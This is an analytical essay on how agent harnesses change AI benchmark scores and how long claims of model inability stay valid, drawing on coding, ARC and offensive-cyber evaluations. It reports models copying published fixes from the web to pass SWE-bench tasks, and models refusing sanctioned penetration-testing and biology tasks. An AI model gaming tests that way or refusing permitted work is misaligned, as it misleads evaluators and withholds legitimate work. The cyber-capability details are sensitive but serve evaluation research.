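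ARC Prize now publishes two scores, one from its standard harness and one from a provider adapter. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses. The provider adapter uses the memory features each company built for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* contains both scores for that model. The scores for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and for Google's Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) dates GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score to November.

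| Model | Games | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official test set | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Official test set | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Official test set | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Official test set | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes a fair point about the 99.9%, but its title goes too far. On the official games, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness raised the score by about 55 points. Changing the harness then added 37. Nobody has reported a score for GPT-5.6 Sol on the official games with its reasoning retained. If retaining it added 25 points, as it did on the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 33%, and the new model would account for the other 67 points.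 Whichever change is made first, most of the rise would come from the model.

The size of the harness effect also depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% is GPT-6 Astra's score at maximum effort, while the 99.9% comes from a lower setting called high.

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference, points |
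|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |

Going from low to maximum effort more than triples the score without the adapter but hardly changes it with the adapter, perhaps because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to redo it every turn. Someone who tested GPT-6 Astra only at low effort in the standard harness would have seen just a fifth of the score it could reach. Each figure comes from one run, since ARC Prize does not average over several, but chance is very unlikely to explain differences this large.

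Comparisons with the spring scores are less exact because the standard harness changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* links to a revised default prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry information forward. This prompt may account for a small part of the rise from 0.43% to 70.3% in the standard harness. But it was clearly not enough by itself, since Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with the new prompt.

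### CORE-Bench: a better model with a worse score

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the output. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models under uniform conditions, ran every model in a standard harness called CORE-Agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in this harness, while its predecessor, Opus 4.1, scored 51%.

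A week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. The team checked this and published the results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The post gives enough figures for a complete comparison of four models.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Effect of Claude Code, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
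| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% | about −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

For the two Opus models, neither the new model nor the new harness helps on its own. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 in the old harness lowers the score by 9 points, and moving Opus 4.1 to the new harness lowers it by about 9 as well. Making both changes raises it by 27 points. The interaction between model and harness is therefore about 45 points, more than the entire improvement. The rise needed both changes, so it makes little sense to attribute it to one or the other.

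The team was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for less capable models, may have hindered a more capable one. Either would be a problem for any test that keeps one harness for years to make its scores comparable. The harness can fall behind the models, and a better new model can then look worse than the old one. The team had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely connected, but said this might no longer be true.

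Corrections to the grading, rather than any change in the model or harness, later raised the score from 78% to 95%. Carlini had found several grading errors. The grader had rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences, and some ambiguous questions had more than one valid answer. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks after checking them by hand, and removed a ninth task because it depended on a dataset that was no longer online.

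The rise from 42% to 95% reflects both a new harness and new grading. Only the 36 points between 42% and 78% measure the effect of the harness, because both of those scores come from the original grading. The post gives no corrected score for Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, though the faulty grader might have lowered that score too.

Nobody had noticed these errors when the best agents scored around 20%. They became visible only once an agent could solve tasks by valid routes that the grading did not allow for. The team observed that the last unsolved tasks on a benchmark are often unsolved because of faulty grading, so a model's failure on them may not be evidence about either the model or the harness.

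### GPT-5 in five harnesses on a real network

All these tests used purpose-built exercises. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) instead had agents and ten security professionals look for flaws in a large university's computer science network, with about 8,000 machines. The researchers scored both groups on the severity and technical difficulty of the flaws they found. Five of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5, each in a different harness.

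| Harness for GPT-5 | Valid findings | Score | Professionals it outscored, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 6 | 53.2 | 5 |
| Codex | 4 | 38.6 | 2 |
| CyAgent | 4 | 19.4 | 0 |
| Incalmo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MAPTA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Depending on the harness, the same model could rank in the middle of a group of professionals, rank below all of them, or score zero. Two harnesses scored zero, for different reasons. The agent in MAPTA refused the task, while the agent in Incalmo got stuck exploring the network because its plan of action was too rigid. GPT-5 did not refuse the task in ARTEMIS, so its refusal in MAPTA is not evidence about its ability.

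In ARTEMIS, built by Lin and colleagues, a supervising agent starts other agents with instructions written for each job, and a separate component checks their findings before submission. The harness also summarises its progress, clears the history and resumes, which lets it work for many hours. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, whereas the researchers counted ten hours of ARTEMIS's work. Some of ARTEMIS's advantage may therefore come from working longer. The experiment can't show how much, because nobody made the other agents continue.

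The scores are also less certain than they appear in the table. Lin and colleagues ran each combination once, and the number of valid findings ranges only from four to six among the agents that found anything. Most of the difference in scores comes from a bonus the researchers designed for severe and difficult flaws.

Lin and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In CyAgent it scored 23.6, about four points more than GPT-5. A version of ARTEMIS with Sonnet 4 doing the detailed work scored 95.2, 42 points more than ARTEMIS with GPT-5 and better than nine of the ten professionals. The gap was much larger in the stronger harness. They attribute this to the strength of the models, but the comparison isn't purely between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, because the supervisor in the higher-scoring version used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

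Even ARTEMIS did not bring out everything GPT-5 could do. The researchers chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then ran it again with hints of varying detail. With these hints, ARTEMIS running GPT-5 found each flaw at least once. The researchers concluded that it had more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than exploiting one. One of the four, which eight of the ten professionals had found, involved a graphical interface that ARTEMIS could not operate properly, so ARTEMIS missed it at least partly because of the harness.

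### Cybench: were the remaining failures due to reasoning?

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks and measured their difficulty by how long the fastest human team took, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven tasks (17.5%), and no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team longer than 11 minutes.

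They attribute the failures on harder tasks to missing "insights", ideas that take even experts time to find. On the hardest task, no model could carry out the attack even after a hint named the technique it needed. This is better evidence than a failure without a hint, because the hint removed one obstacle.

They also compared four harnesses, with three attempts per task. In the basic one, the agent wrote down its reflections and plans before each command. In another it wrote only commands, a third gave it fuller control of the terminal, and the last added web search.

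| Model | Basic agent | Commands only | Fuller terminal | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Across the four harnesses, Claude's scores differed by at most two tasks and GPT-4o's by at most three. With the fuller terminal, Claude scored slightly higher and GPT-4o much lower, so the effect depended on the model. None of the harnesses got either model past the 11-minute mark.

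The experiment tested only some parts of the harness, so it doesn't show that the harness hardly mattered. All four versions stopped after 15 turns and accepted at most 6,000 tokens of input, and the basic agent kept only its last three exchanges, even fewer than the original InterCode harness kept. A task that takes a human team several hours may well need more than 15 commands, so these limits could have caused failures that looked like a lack of insight.

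Lin and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 55% in CyAgent, Cybench's own harness, by December 2025. A better model had roughly tripled the best score without a new kind of harness, which fits the view that reasoning was a major obstacle in 2024. There is still no result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a harness with a longer memory and a larger budget, so something other than weak reasoning may have caused some of its failures. The 55% figure is also old by now. Sperisen and colleagues, who used newer models in their retest, think that capture-the-flag tests in general may be close to saturation, the point at which the best agents solve nearly everything.

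Lin and colleagues also ran GPT-5 on Cybench in both harnesses. It solved 45.9% of the tasks in CyAgent and 48.6% in ARTEMIS, a difference of about one task, which they attributed to chance. On the university network, the same change of harness had nearly tripled GPT-5's score. Their explanation is that ARTEMIS improves planning and organisation, which matter less when a task involves a single machine, but adds no knowledge of security.

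## When changing the harness changes little

On Cybench, GPT-5 did about equally well in two harnesses. Several larger comparisons, mostly on programming tasks, have also found that the choice of harness barely affects the score. When an agent's failure is taken as evidence that it can't do a task, a skeptic can suggest that it would have succeeded in a better harness. That suggestion is less convincing if the original harness was good and good harnesses perform about equally.

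### METR's harnesses against Claude Code and Codex

METR measures most of its time horizons in two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop like the one Palisade used, while Triframe adds deliberation before every action. One copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, several more rate the proposals, and the harness carries out the best-rated one. Sceptics thought both harnesses must understate what models can do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into their own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex.

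In February 2026, METR compared its own harnesses with Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.5 and with Codex, OpenAI's harness, for GPT-5. It had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, the harness that seemed better for each model of the two METR used. To check whether the differences could be chance, it used a bootstrap, which repeats the comparison on many random samples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. GPT-5 may have done slightly worse in Codex, but neither difference was statistically significant.

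METR also looked for signs that it had treated the two products unfairly. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers for containing extra spaces or line breaks, so METR scored those runs again. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at the 8-million-token limit, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

METR thought that Claude Code and Codex might still do moderately better with small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early. People mostly use these products interactively, but METR's tasks involve no human. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

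The result of this comparison also may not hold for weaker harnesses. Guo and colleagues report public results for GPT-5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, ranging from 33.9% in Mini-SWE-Agent to 49.6% in Codex. Codex can therefore do much better than one harness even if it does no better than another.

### The rerun as a control

A difference between two harnesses means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same harness. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service test by 26.7 points. But the test had only 15 tasks, so this was a net change of four tasks. GPT-4o did better on six tasks and worse on two, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time.

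Rerunning the same model in the same harness on the same tasks gives a baseline for judging the effect of changing the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) used reruns to judge three widely used programming harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and never condenses the history. Claude Code and OpenCode add file tools, much longer instructions and compaction of the history.

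Liu and Han ran seven models in all three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software. All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks, which human annotators expected to take more than an hour, and four also attempted 447 easier ones. The results for four of the models on the hardest tasks show the pattern. Each number comes from one complete run.

| Tasks solved, out of 45 | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
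|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

Each harness scored highest with two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied for first with the remaining one. Averaged over all seven models, the harnesses' scores differed by at most 1.5 points.

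The outcomes of individual tasks changed much more than the totals. At the median, a rerun or a change of harness each changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, or about six, while a change of model changed 26%. The totals stayed steady because gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

Liu and Han also checked whether some tasks reliably needed a particular harness. One set of comparisons tested pairs of harnesses on the same task in two rounds, and in 12 cases exactly one of the two harnesses solved the task in each round. It was the same harness both times in five of those cases and a different one in the other seven. So when a new harness solves a task that an old one failed, the old one might also have solved it on another try.

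A statistically significant difference between harnesses in one run can disappear when another run is included. On the larger pool, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

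The evidence that harnesses performed alike is also limited, because with only 45 tasks, Liu and Han's method would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. But in the larger pool, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses on one model. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were within 2 points of each other.

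One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses, apparently because of a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, although the improvement could be due to chance.

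With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode also scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks, and the lead appeared in both runs. On the easier pool, the two harnesses differed by less than 2 points. Liu and Han do not identify a cause.

A strong model could also do without seemingly essential parts of its harness. Removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, removing its command line or using a year-old release each left Claude Opus 5 within one task of its usual score on the hardest set. The model presumably found another way to do the same work.

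Harnesses differed more in cost than in success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per attempt as the cheapest. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was distinguishable from zero, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Two harnesses that perform equally well with ample tokens could therefore score very differently under a tight token limit.

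### Small differences near the top of the scale

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the harness mattered even less. They repaired a popular programming benchmark and ran three downloadable models in three harnesses on all 642 remaining tasks.

| Tasks solved | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
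| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between individual runs. The model and harness shares look small partly because they describe the outcomes of single attempts, which depend heavily on the task and on luck. Averaged over the three models, the harnesses' scores ranged from 92.2% to 95.2%, so the harness's 0.3% share corresponds to a spread of about 3 points.

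The high scores also left little room for a harness to help, since a model that solves 96% of the tasks can gain at most 4 points. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, had the most room to improve, and its score varied the most between harnesses, by 7.5 points overall. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. The study is good evidence that competent harnesses perform similarly on tasks a model can already do, but weaker evidence about tasks the model usually fails.

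### Experiments that found large differences

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, reached a very different conclusion. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each question. One harness was a ReAct loop, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before carrying it out.

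| Harder GAIA questions | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Opus 4.7's scores differed by 28 points across harnesses, but ReAct had a web browser where the others had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. The difference therefore combines the effects of the tools and of how the harness organised the work. Between the two harnesses with identical tools, Opus's scores differed by only about 1 point.

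The table also leaves out attempts that ended because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service, which mostly affected the two planning harnesses. Counting those attempts as failures halves the gap for Opus to 14 points.

Before the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, which contradicts the prediction.

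The different tools complicate this result as well. Between the two harnesses with the same tools, the gap on the harder questions was 26 points for Haiku, about 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which fits Starace's prediction. But it was 11 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model than Haiku. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites another benchmark, Harness-Bench, on which weaker models were more sensitive to the harness. This may be a general tendency, but an evaluator cannot assume that a strong model will do well in any harness.

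On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher on CORE-Bench with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) later reported that Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of 39 CORE-Bench tasks with CORE-Agent, compared with 42% in the original test. The task sets differ, so the scores are not directly comparable. But if corrected grading explains much of the rise, the harness accounted for less of the original gap than it seemed to.

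OpenCode and CORE-Agent both scored 82.1% on the 39 tasks, but their results differed on 12. Since the totals are equal, each harness must have solved six tasks that the other failed. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, but we would need reruns to know how many.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found more evidence that the choice of harness matters. Harnesses written for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a set of programming tasks. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

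*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard's data to see whether different harnesses rank models in the same order. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, its estimates ranged from 0.15 on the web-browsing test to 0.85 on CORE-Bench, with wide uncertainty. It also concluded that a harness can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. But the leaderboard rarely repeated the same combination of model, harness and task, so the data cannot fully separate such effects from chance.

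Public leaderboards show even larger differences. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined models submitted to SWE-bench in at least two harnesses and found that the median model's scores ranged over 15.6 points. Repeat submissions with the same model and a harness of the same name had a median range of only 5.4 points.

That comparison is less controlled than Liu and Han's. Some models appeared in six or eight harnesses, and the gap between the best and worst results tends to widen as more harnesses are included. Developers could also improve a harness between submissions, so the repeats were not true reruns. One combination rose from 198 solved tasks to 314 under the same name.

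### Removing a handicap

Many of these results make sense if harnesses affect scores mainly by hindering the model, so that removing a severe handicap helps much more than swapping one competent harness for another. Meta's answer format left no room for reasoning, and the original InterCode harness showed the model only its last five commands. Fixing such problems raised scores a lot. By contrast, the harnesses that METR and Liu and Han compared all let the model run commands, see the results and work for a long time.

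In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the model GLM 5.1 in the OpenClaw harness on 350 programming tasks and compared two adapters for connecting the harness to the benchmark. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text file in a strict format that lists every altered line. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's software produced the patch.

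The minimal adapter scored 19.3% and the full one 71.2%, averaged over three runs each. (Liu and Han cite slightly different figures for the same comparison, 19.1% and 73.4%.) With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of the patches were too badly formatted for the grading software to apply.

The remaining 30.9% of patches produced all the successes, so about 62% of the usable patches were correct:

19.3 / 30.9 ≈ 0.62

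If the unusable patches had contained solutions as good as those in the usable ones, the minimal adapter would have scored about 62%. By this estimate, formatting accounts for roughly 43 points of the 52-point gap between the adapters. The estimate is rough because the usable patches may have come from easier tasks. Still, GLM 5.1 could repair far more software than its first score indicated.

If "severe handicap" meant anything whose removal produced a large gain, the explanation would be circular and could never be wrong. Here the unusable patches (69.1%) reveal the handicap without the second score. The responses that OpenCode cut off and the commands that the original InterCode harness could not read revealed handicaps in the same way. An evaluator can find such obstacles by reading the trajectories, before anyone builds a better harness.

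### Differences that handicaps do not explain

Zheng and colleagues also compared seven harnesses with full adapters, using three runs for each combination. With Qwen 3.6-flash, scores still ranged from 38.5% to 62.8%, a difference of 24.3 points. With GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the range was about 10 points.

Much of that spread comes from GenericAgent, which is designed to use few tokens, and an automatically modified version of it. Without those two, the ranges fall to 10.3 points for Qwen, 4.4 for GLM and 5.6 for DeepSeek. Zheng and colleagues do not identify a specific obstacle like the broken patches, though GenericAgent's low token use could be called a handicap. A harness called Hermes Agent came first with all three models, whereas none of Liu and Han's harnesses led consistently.

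Well-developed harnesses can also suit different models. In *SciWorkBench*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on 98 scientific research tasks.

| Mean score | Claude Code | Codex | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 | +14.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 | +6.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 | −15.5 |

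The average difference is almost exactly zero, but Gemini 3.5 Flash scores about two fifths lower with the worse harness than with the better one. None of the four models comes from Anthropic or OpenAI, so some of the gaps may reflect hidden problems in connecting a model to another company's product. Without reruns or a diagnosis of the failures, it is unclear whether the gaps reflect handicaps in the earlier sense, a poor match between model and harness, or partly chance.

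This limits what an average can show about a claim that a model cannot do a task. Such claims usually concern one model, and two harnesses that are equally good on average may differ greatly for that model. On CORE-Bench, for example, Claude Code scored higher than CORE-Agent with Opus 4.5 but lower with Opus 4.1.

Most of the evidence that changing the harness makes little difference comes from programming, where developers have spent years refining harnesses and a model can often check its work by running tests. Finding an unknown flaw in a network is a less well-defined task, and GPT-5's scores on the university network varied widely between harnesses. Nobody has repeated Liu and Han's experiment, with the same controls, on vulnerability discovery.

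### Gains from finding the published answer

A better score can also come from access to the answer. SWE-bench tasks are real problems that programmers have already fixed, and the fixes are public. When Liu and Han first ran their agents with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), while Claude models did so in 4 of 445.

Among the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that retrieved the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded all results from runs with web access and blocked the network instead of relying on an instruction in the prompt. If they had compared a harness with web access against one without it, the extra passes could have been mistaken for better elicitation.

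Dan and colleagues found the same problem in the older version of their benchmark. One leading model had copied solutions from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

The harness can also contain answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that a harness supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service test, included test items among the examples in its prompt. They noticed this only after paying for a full set of runs, when they used a language model to search the logs, and they removed that harness from their analysis.

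## From past reversals to a short shelf life: the argument and its objections

Some reported failures disappeared when another team changed the harness, but in other comparisons a new harness made almost no difference. This makes it hard to say how long a claim that a model cannot do something stays reliable. The reversals suggest that such claims have a short shelf life, but that phrase can mean two things.

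### Claims that were false and claims that lapsed

When a later test overturns a finding using the same model, the original claim was false from the start. GPT-4 Turbo could already solve Meta's buffer overflow tests in April 2024, so the two months until Naptime show only how long the error went unnoticed. They don't show how fast harnesses were improving, because Glazunov and Brand had been building Naptime since mid-2023, well before Meta published its results.

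After a mixed reversal, the original claim may have been true until a better model came out. This can happen only to a claim about AI in general or about "current models". GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, proves nothing about what GPT-5.5 could do.

*Frontier Lag* estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts of papers testing language models state their conclusions about "AI" as a category. It also finds that the median paper tested a model behind the best one then available by about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on an index of general capability. The gap was only about a third as large among the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with an index score, so the typical gap may be smaller. Even so, a claim about AI in general can be out of date before it is published.

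### Four intervals and no average

| Reported failure | Date of failure | Date of success | Interval | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflow | April 2024 | June 2024 | about 2 months | Harness and number of attempts |
| Google DeepMind's agent on InterCode-CTF | March 2024 | December 2024 | about 9 months | Model, harness, attempts and set of exercises |
| RAND's hacking challenges | August 2025 | April 2026 | about 8 months | Model, and an agent in place of a person with a chatbot |
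| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | November 2026 | about 8 months | Model and harness |

Only the CyberSecEval 2 interval comes from a reversal on the same model. The other three claims may have been true when they were made. The intervals also depend on the dates chosen. The RAND interval uses the dates of the AI systems tested, and counting to the retest's publication in June 2026 would give ten months.

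The four intervals average a little under seven months, but this doesn't show how long a typical claim lasts, because the table contains only overturned claims. Suppose evaluators publish twenty claims that agents can't do a task, all on the same day. Four are overturned after 2, 8, 8 and 9 months, and the other sixteen still stand three years later. The four average under seven months even though 80% of the claims have lasted at least three years. Nobody can calculate an average for all twenty, because the remaining sixteen may be overturned next month or never.

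### The argument

The case for a short shelf life has to rest on an argument about how such claims work, not on an average. It has four premises:

1. The evidence for the claim is that the model failed under the conditions people had tried by a certain date.
2. The model might succeed under some condition that nobody had tried.
3. People outside the evaluating team can find that condition for as long as the model remains available.
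4. The evaluator cannot put an upper limit on how much better the model would then do.

Therefore the claim weakens with time unless somebody retests it.

The first premise only defines a failure-based claim. Many published claims also rest on other evidence, such as a reading of the trajectories or a test with hints, and the argument applies less strongly to them.

The conclusion needs qualifying even if all four premises hold. A model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) stay fixed does not become more capable over time, but people's knowledge of how to use it changes. The claim that no known method gets the model to do a task can therefore be true one year and false the next, even though whether any possible method could work has not changed.

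Time can also strengthen a claim. Suppose evaluators think there is an even chance that a model has an ability it failed to show. If it does have it, and many skilled people are looking and would publish a success, perhaps there is an 80% chance of a published success within a year. After a year without one, the probability that the model has the ability falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

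If hardly anyone is looking and the chance of a published success is only 10%, the same year without one lowers the probability only from 50% to 47%. A claim therefore weakens when methods improve and nobody applies them to the model in question. This probably happens with most older models, since few people have reason to spend weeks on one after a better one comes out.

### Remembered reversals and uncounted failures

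There is good evidence that techniques discovered after a model's release can raise its scores. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed methods such as giving a model tools, prompting it to reason step by step and choosing among many candidate answers. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation C does as well with a technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C.

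Most of the measured techniques had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. For example, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation.

These figures come mostly from papers that introduced the techniques, and researchers seldom write papers about techniques that didn't help. Even the successful techniques had narrow effects. For example, training a model to follow human instructions greatly improved how well it followed them but didn't improve its scores on many other language benchmarks.

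The same bias affects the history of reversals. People write about a new harness that raises a score from 0.05 to 1.00 and cite it for years, but a team that spends a month on a failed task and fails again may have nothing to publish. As a result, nobody knows what proportion of inability claims would survive a determined retest. *Frontier Lag* identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, which would be a good place to start counting, but it did not rerun any of their tests. It also warns that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", so using an old model does not make a paper's conclusion wrong.

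Without such a count, the premise that an untried condition might help is too easy to accept, because every failed test leaves some condition untried. The premise is stronger when the trajectories show a specific handicap, such as commands that the harness could not read, and weaker when skilled people have already worked hard to make the model succeed.

OpenAI made such an effort before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as an expert attacker with a seven-figure computing budget could make it. They gave it a terminal and a web browser and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its successes, to train it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises. Its score on professional-level exercises kept out of training rose so little that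 the change could have been due to chance. On five simulated networks, it still scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints.

They also tried training on another model's successful solutions and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible commands at each step, but neither method added more than four percentage points. They estimated that gpt-oss would have needed 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones.

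This is much better evidence of inability than a single test in a plain harness. But most of the failures Wallace and colleagues observed had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long its tools could run, wrote commands the tools could not parse, and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Better harnesses have removed some such obstacles elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues put most of their effort into training, and they list their simple harness among the reasons they may have underestimated the model.

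In the biology tests, further training overturned one of the model's failures but not another. The released model scored zero on a set of long written questions because it refused to answer them. After training that removed the refusals and added biological material, it did better than the human experts. It still fell short of the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training data specifically for that skill.

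A finding that no model can do a task can quickly go out of date. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that no model had yet completed AISI's "Cooling Tower" range, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Soon afterwards, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The result for GPT-5.5 still held, but it was no longer true that no AI could complete the range.

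### Who could find the missing condition

Retraining a model requires more access than sending it text, but anyone who can send it text can change its prompt, tools and number of attempts. Project Zero and Palisade both overturned results this way using OpenAI's models, whose weights they never had.

| What an outsider can do | Downloadable model | Model on a company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Change the harness | Yes | Yes, within the company's rules |
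| Retrain the model | Yes, with suitable hardware | Only if the company offers it |
| Keep using the model after the company withdraws it | Yes | No |

Being able to withdraw a model matters most for a safety argument. Goemans and colleagues point out that a company cannot effectively take a downloadable model offline, because people can copy and share it, and they conclude that a safety case for such a model needs more foresight. *Safety Cases* suggests that a developer could watch for better harnesses and withdraw a model that becomes dangerous, but only if the developer has kept the weights secure. The same failed test therefore gives weaker assurance about a downloadable model, because that assurance has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

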